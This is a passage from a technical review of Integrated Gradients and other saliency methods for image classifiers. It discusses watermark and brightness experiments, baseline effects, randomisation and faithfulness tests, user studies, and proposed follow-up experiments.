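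A high ratio in all three groups may not be a mistake. A network trained without the watermark was slightly less accurate on images that contained it, so the watermark did affect its output. A network trained with the watermark equally often on cats and dogs may have learned to subtract it from the image. Clark and colleagues want a method to highlight only features that carry information about the label, but IG describes any contribution to the network's output. This doesn't explain why the first two groups have such similar ratios, though, since only the first lost accuracy when the watermark no longer predicted the label.

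### Brightness and the baseline

The pale watermark adds both edges and brightness to an image, and either could attract attribution. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 1 was the darkest value and 0 the brightest, and trained new networks. The Laplace filter's absolute output is the same under both codes, and the new networks classified about as well as the old ones. But the watermark's values were now close to zero, IG's default baseline.

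For both groups of networks that had seen watermarks in training, IG's ratio was now lower with the watermark than without it. In the networks that had never seen one, the watermark made no visible difference. The results for GradientSHAP and LRP-ε also reversed. Deconvolution, which has no multiplier and passes only positive signals backwards through the network, still gave the watermark a high ratio, as did the other version of LRP.

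This is the strongest evidence in the study that the multiplier matters for trained networks. Reversing the code while keeping a baseline of zero has the same effect as keeping the code and using a white baseline. For a network $F$ and its reversed version $G(z) = F(1 - z)$, the attributions are

$$z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G(\alpha z)}{\partial z_i}\, d\alpha = (x_i - 1)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(1 + \alpha(x - 1)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad x = 1 - z.$$

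A defender of IG could reply that it correctly measured contributions to the difference between the photograph's score and a white image's score, and that a nearly white watermark contributes little to that difference. But people looking for a fault don't know its colour in advance. With a white baseline, the watermark these networks relied on would have looked less important than the bare photograph in the same place.

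The second experiment changed the brightness of whole images. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs, which they stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In one training set, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. They left the third set unchanged. The networks trained on the first set scored 0.97 on similar images but 0.64 when lightness was no longer a clue, so they depended heavily on lightness.

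For IG, the share of importance on the lightness channel rose for brightened images and fell for darkened ones in all three groups of networks. This is the pattern copying would produce. The average lightness was 1/3 in the darkened images, 1/2 in the unchanged ones and 2/3 in the brightened ones, so the multiplier for lightness doubles from the darkest to the brightest. Training had some effect, since the distributions lay further apart in the networks that had learned to use lightness. Only Deconvolution behaved as hoped, giving lightness more weight in both darkened and brightened images, but only when lightness had been a clue in training.

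### Whether signed maps would have done better

Both experiments compute their ratios from absolute values, so Sundararajan and Taly's objection applies. An informative watermark should push the score towards "dog" in almost every image, while an uninformative one might push it in either direction, and absolute values hide this difference.

Clark and colleagues seem to have kept the signs in only one analysis, which used singular value decomposition to find the pattern that accounts for most of the variation between the maps of different images. The watermark was visible in that pattern for every method and every training set, and for IG the pattern also resembled the one from the Laplace filter. But they first subtracted the average map, which removes any contribution that has the same sign and size in every image, and they displayed the absolute value of the pattern. So the analysis can't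 show whether the signs would have identified the networks that relied on the watermark.

Completeness guarantees that the signed scores contain this information somewhere. Let $x$ be a photograph and $x^{w}$ the same photograph with the watermark. With the same baseline, the baseline's score cancels, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x^{w}) - \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x^{w}) - F(x).$$

The right-hand side is the watermark's effect on the score. For "dog", this effect should on average be clearly positive in the first group of networks and close to zero in the second. It is still unclear whether IG places this difference on the watermark or spreads it over the animal.

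Repeating the experiment with signed sums over the watermark area would resolve the disagreement. The area contains 5,949 colour values, so if their noise is independent, summing improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 77. If the signed sums separate the first two groups under both colour codes, the display caused the original failure to separate them. If they separate them under only one code, what IG can find depends on the baseline. Running local IG on the same networks would then show whether removing the multiplier helps. The code is public, so the experiment would be easy to run.

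The evidence so far favours the copying view on this question, at least for absolute maps with a black baseline. It comes from small two-class convolutional networks with default settings, and Clark and colleagues did not vary the architecture.

### What people take from a map

Adebayo, who led the 2018 test, later studied with Muelly and colleagues how people use attribution maps. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), they asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the model's prediction and an attribution map. They then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale, and gave a reason.

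Some of the models had faults. One had learned from images in which the background gave away the class, and another from images with wrong labels. The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With IG's maps, the median rating was the same for the model that relied on backgrounds as for the sound model. With the other two methods, it fell from 4 for the sound model to 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. This fits the claim that IG's maps look plausible whatever the network does, but the evidence is weak because the medians come from 54 people and a five-point scale.

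Participants rejected the model with wrong labels under all three methods, but overwhelmingly because of its predictions. Adebayo's team found that people judged the models across the study mainly by their predictions, even when shown a map. Participants were least decisive about the model with misleading backgrounds.

In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues placed all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of bamboo, and trained a network that could then classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. They compared each method's maps with an ideal map that had all its importance on the background. IG had the highest SSIM of 15 methods, at 0.70, against 0.62 for the plain gradient. But IG's multiplier gives a bright sky high scores in any network, so we can't tell how much of the 0.70 reflects learning without the scores of a network that ignored the sky.

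Wrong labels changed the maps less. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, the map of a mislabelled image had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 with the map of the same image from a network that had learned the correct label. This held for every method they tested, including those that pass the randomisation test.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports a later, larger experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on a spurious signal and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a concept-based explanation, a ranking of training images or no explanation. As the title indicates, the researchers doubt that such explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspects. They tested IG only outside the user study, so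 this result applies to IG only by analogy.

Text offers a useful comparison because readers of a text map can't recognise a copied picture in it. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), people looked for clues planted in film reviews, such as male pronouns in positive reviews and female pronouns in negative ones. They worked from explanations of reviews that the model had misclassified. They found the clues more often with a method that also draws on influential training examples than with IG, but they spent more time with that method and queried the model more often, which may have helped them. So removing the copied picture doesn't by itself make IG's scores the best guide for people.

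These studies support neither side fully. Adebayo's 2018 claim that people judge maps by eye may be true, but in the 2020 study people mostly judged the model without using the map. Sundararajan and Taly's claim that signs and a common scale would help is untested, since none of the studies varied either.

An experiment could test this by showing people two IG maps of the same photograph, one from the trained network and one from a randomised network, and asking which network has been trained. The predictions would be hidden. There would be four versions, with signed or absolute maps and a shared or separate scale. About 200 independent answers per version would be enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from guessing with 80% power. For a fair test on the shared scale, the experimenters would have to adjust the random output weights until the two networks' scores vary equally from image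 to image, or brightness alone would give away the answer. If people succeed only with signed maps on a shared scale, the display is the problem. If they fail with all four versions, the scores may differ, but not in a way that people can see.

### Networks with known answers

To find out whether a method is right, researchers need a network whose reasoning they know. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, trained such networks on simple images. Each image is black, 64 by 64 pixels, and may contain the letter A or B, a 10 by 10 white box and a 4 by 4 white box. The researchers chose a rule for the labels, trained a network on it, and checked on new images that the network followed the rule. One simple rule was "class 1 if the large box is present", and the complex rules combined several objects.

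Each method's score was the share of its total attribution that fell on the objects that mattered, and more than half was counted as a success. Under the simple rules, IG, LRP and DeepLIFT did well on average, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Under the complex rules, IG and the other leading methods barely reached one half on average, and only one version of LRP, under one rule, succeeded on every kind of image. IG's maps highlighted nearly every object in the image whichever rule the network followed.

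IG ranks near the top here and the plain gradient near the bottom, although the plain gradient passes the randomisation test. These results need not conflict, because the black background favours IG. In an image that contains both boxes, with a rule that depends only on the large one, a map of equally strong noise everywhere would place 100/4,096 of its total in the large box, or 2.4%. Multiplying the noise by the image removes the background and raises the large box's share to 100/116, or 86%. IG would therefore clear the threshold on this image even if the network were untrained.

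Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. All the methods did worse, and in the least favourable images they all fell far short of one half even under the simple rules. Kim and colleagues describe their results on black backgrounds as a rough upper bound on how well the methods would work in more realistic settings. For IG, the multiplier is one reason the bound is so high.

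Another limit appears with one of the complex rules, where the class is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 if only the large box is present. The letter matters only when the large box is missing. For images with the large box and the letter B, most methods gave more attribution to the letter, although the network ignored it there. The absence of the small box is part of the correct explanation, but a map with a black baseline can't mark an absent object on a black background.

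### Newer networks and conflicting measures

Recent studies have run both the randomisation test and faithfulness tests on the same architectures. The most detailed figures for IG come from *qZACH-ViT*, the small vision transformer for medical images. By cosine similarity, IG's maps changed most after full randomisation, but the study's other measures rank the methods differently:

| Method | Cosine after randomisation | Overlap of top 10% of patches | Deletion score (lower is better) | SaCo (higher is better) |
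|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.628 | 0.225 | 0.310 | 0.220 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.259 | 0.302 | 0.304 |
| Token Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.189 | 0.341 | 0.188 |
| The model's own map | 0.963 | 0.109 | 0.339 | 0.207 |
| RISE | 0.999 | 0.096 | 0.356 | 0.089 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | 0.141 | 0.279 | 0.470 |

The deletion score measures how well the model keeps its prediction as patches are removed, starting with the highest-scored. SaCo tests whether higher-scored groups of patches affect the prediction more. The two rollout methods trace the transformer's attention from layer to layer, while RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes.

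The developer describes IG as the method most clearly sensitive to the weights under all four randomisation measures, but the table doesn't support this. IG changed less than every method except Attention Rollout, both in the overlap of the most important patches and in rank correlation (0.086 for IG and 0.158 for Attention Rollout). IG's maps shared 22.5% of their top patches, while independent rankings would share about 10%. With 28 images, an overlap of 22.5% is far more than chance would produce if the patches' ranks were independent. The multiplier could explain the overlap, because bright patches tend to stay bright in both maps.

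Neither measure predicts faithfulness. The two faithfulness scores rank the six methods in the same order, with Gradient Attention Rollout first and RISE last. The rank correlation between faithfulness and change in cosine is 0.03. When change is measured by overlap, the correlation is −0.54, so methods that changed more tended to be less faithful, although six methods are too few to establish a trend.

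Results on larger networks support the same conclusion. In *Playing the network backward*, LRP-ε kept some structure in its maps on the randomised VGG-16. It was also the best existing method at placing attribution on the marked object, and it led the pixel-flipping test of faithfulness. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the method that kept the most structure located objects better than the plain gradient (0.509 against 0.411 on a scale up to 1). Tuned versions of it were slightly more sensitive to the weights and reached 0.711, the best result. Retaining structure does not seem to have harmed these methods, and more sensitivity went with better localisation only within one family of methods.

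Guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation test most clearly in 2018, also beat IG on VGG-16 in *Hidden Monotonicity*, on all six measures of localisation, faithfulness and stability. The researchers chose the best layer for guided backpropagation but not for IG, so the comparison favours guided backpropagation. One of the faithfulness measures also rated a random map above IG (3.570 against 4.838, where lower is better), which casts as much doubt on the measure as on IG.

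Results from a weather model show how a clear pass can depend on scale. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays attributions for the atmospheric forecasting model Aurora. The researchers used IG with a blurred copy of the input as the baseline and randomised the whole model with five random seeds for each of three forecasts. In all 15 runs, IG's maps collapsed to nearly constant fields, with about 0.006% of the original variation remaining. When the researchers randomised the model step by step from the output, the maps collapsed completely only once the layers that read the input were also random.

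This result comes from comparing the maps on their original scale, as Sundararajan and Taly would want. Rescaling each map could still have brought out a faint copy of the input. Koprolin and colleagues tested only one forecasting model with one baseline.

The evidence here favours the test's critics. A method's score on the test depends heavily on the measure used, and in these studies it does not predict how well the method locates objects or identifies the pixels a network uses. But Kim and colleagues' black backgrounds and the masks around objects have their own biases, so the faithfulness results can't simply replace the randomisation test.

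To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to compare standard IG with all the repairs on the same networks: local IG, noise baselines, Blur IG, IDGI and competition among classes. They would need a plain convolutional network, one with skip connections and a transformer, because the theory predicts different amounts of noise in each. They would also need signed and absolute versions of every map, each on both a shared and a separate scale. They would then apply the randomisation test, a faithfulness test, and Kim and colleagues' rules on natural backgrounds. Two controls would expose loopholes in the tests: pure noise, and an edge detector's output multiplied by the class score.

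With ten methods, the rank correlation between the randomisation results and the known answers would have to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. If local IG and IDGI beat standard IG on natural backgrounds, the multiplier is the main fault. If signed IG on a shared scale does as well as those two methods, the main fault is the display. If pure noise does best in the randomisation test and worst everywhere else, the test needs replacing, whatever researchers decide about IG.
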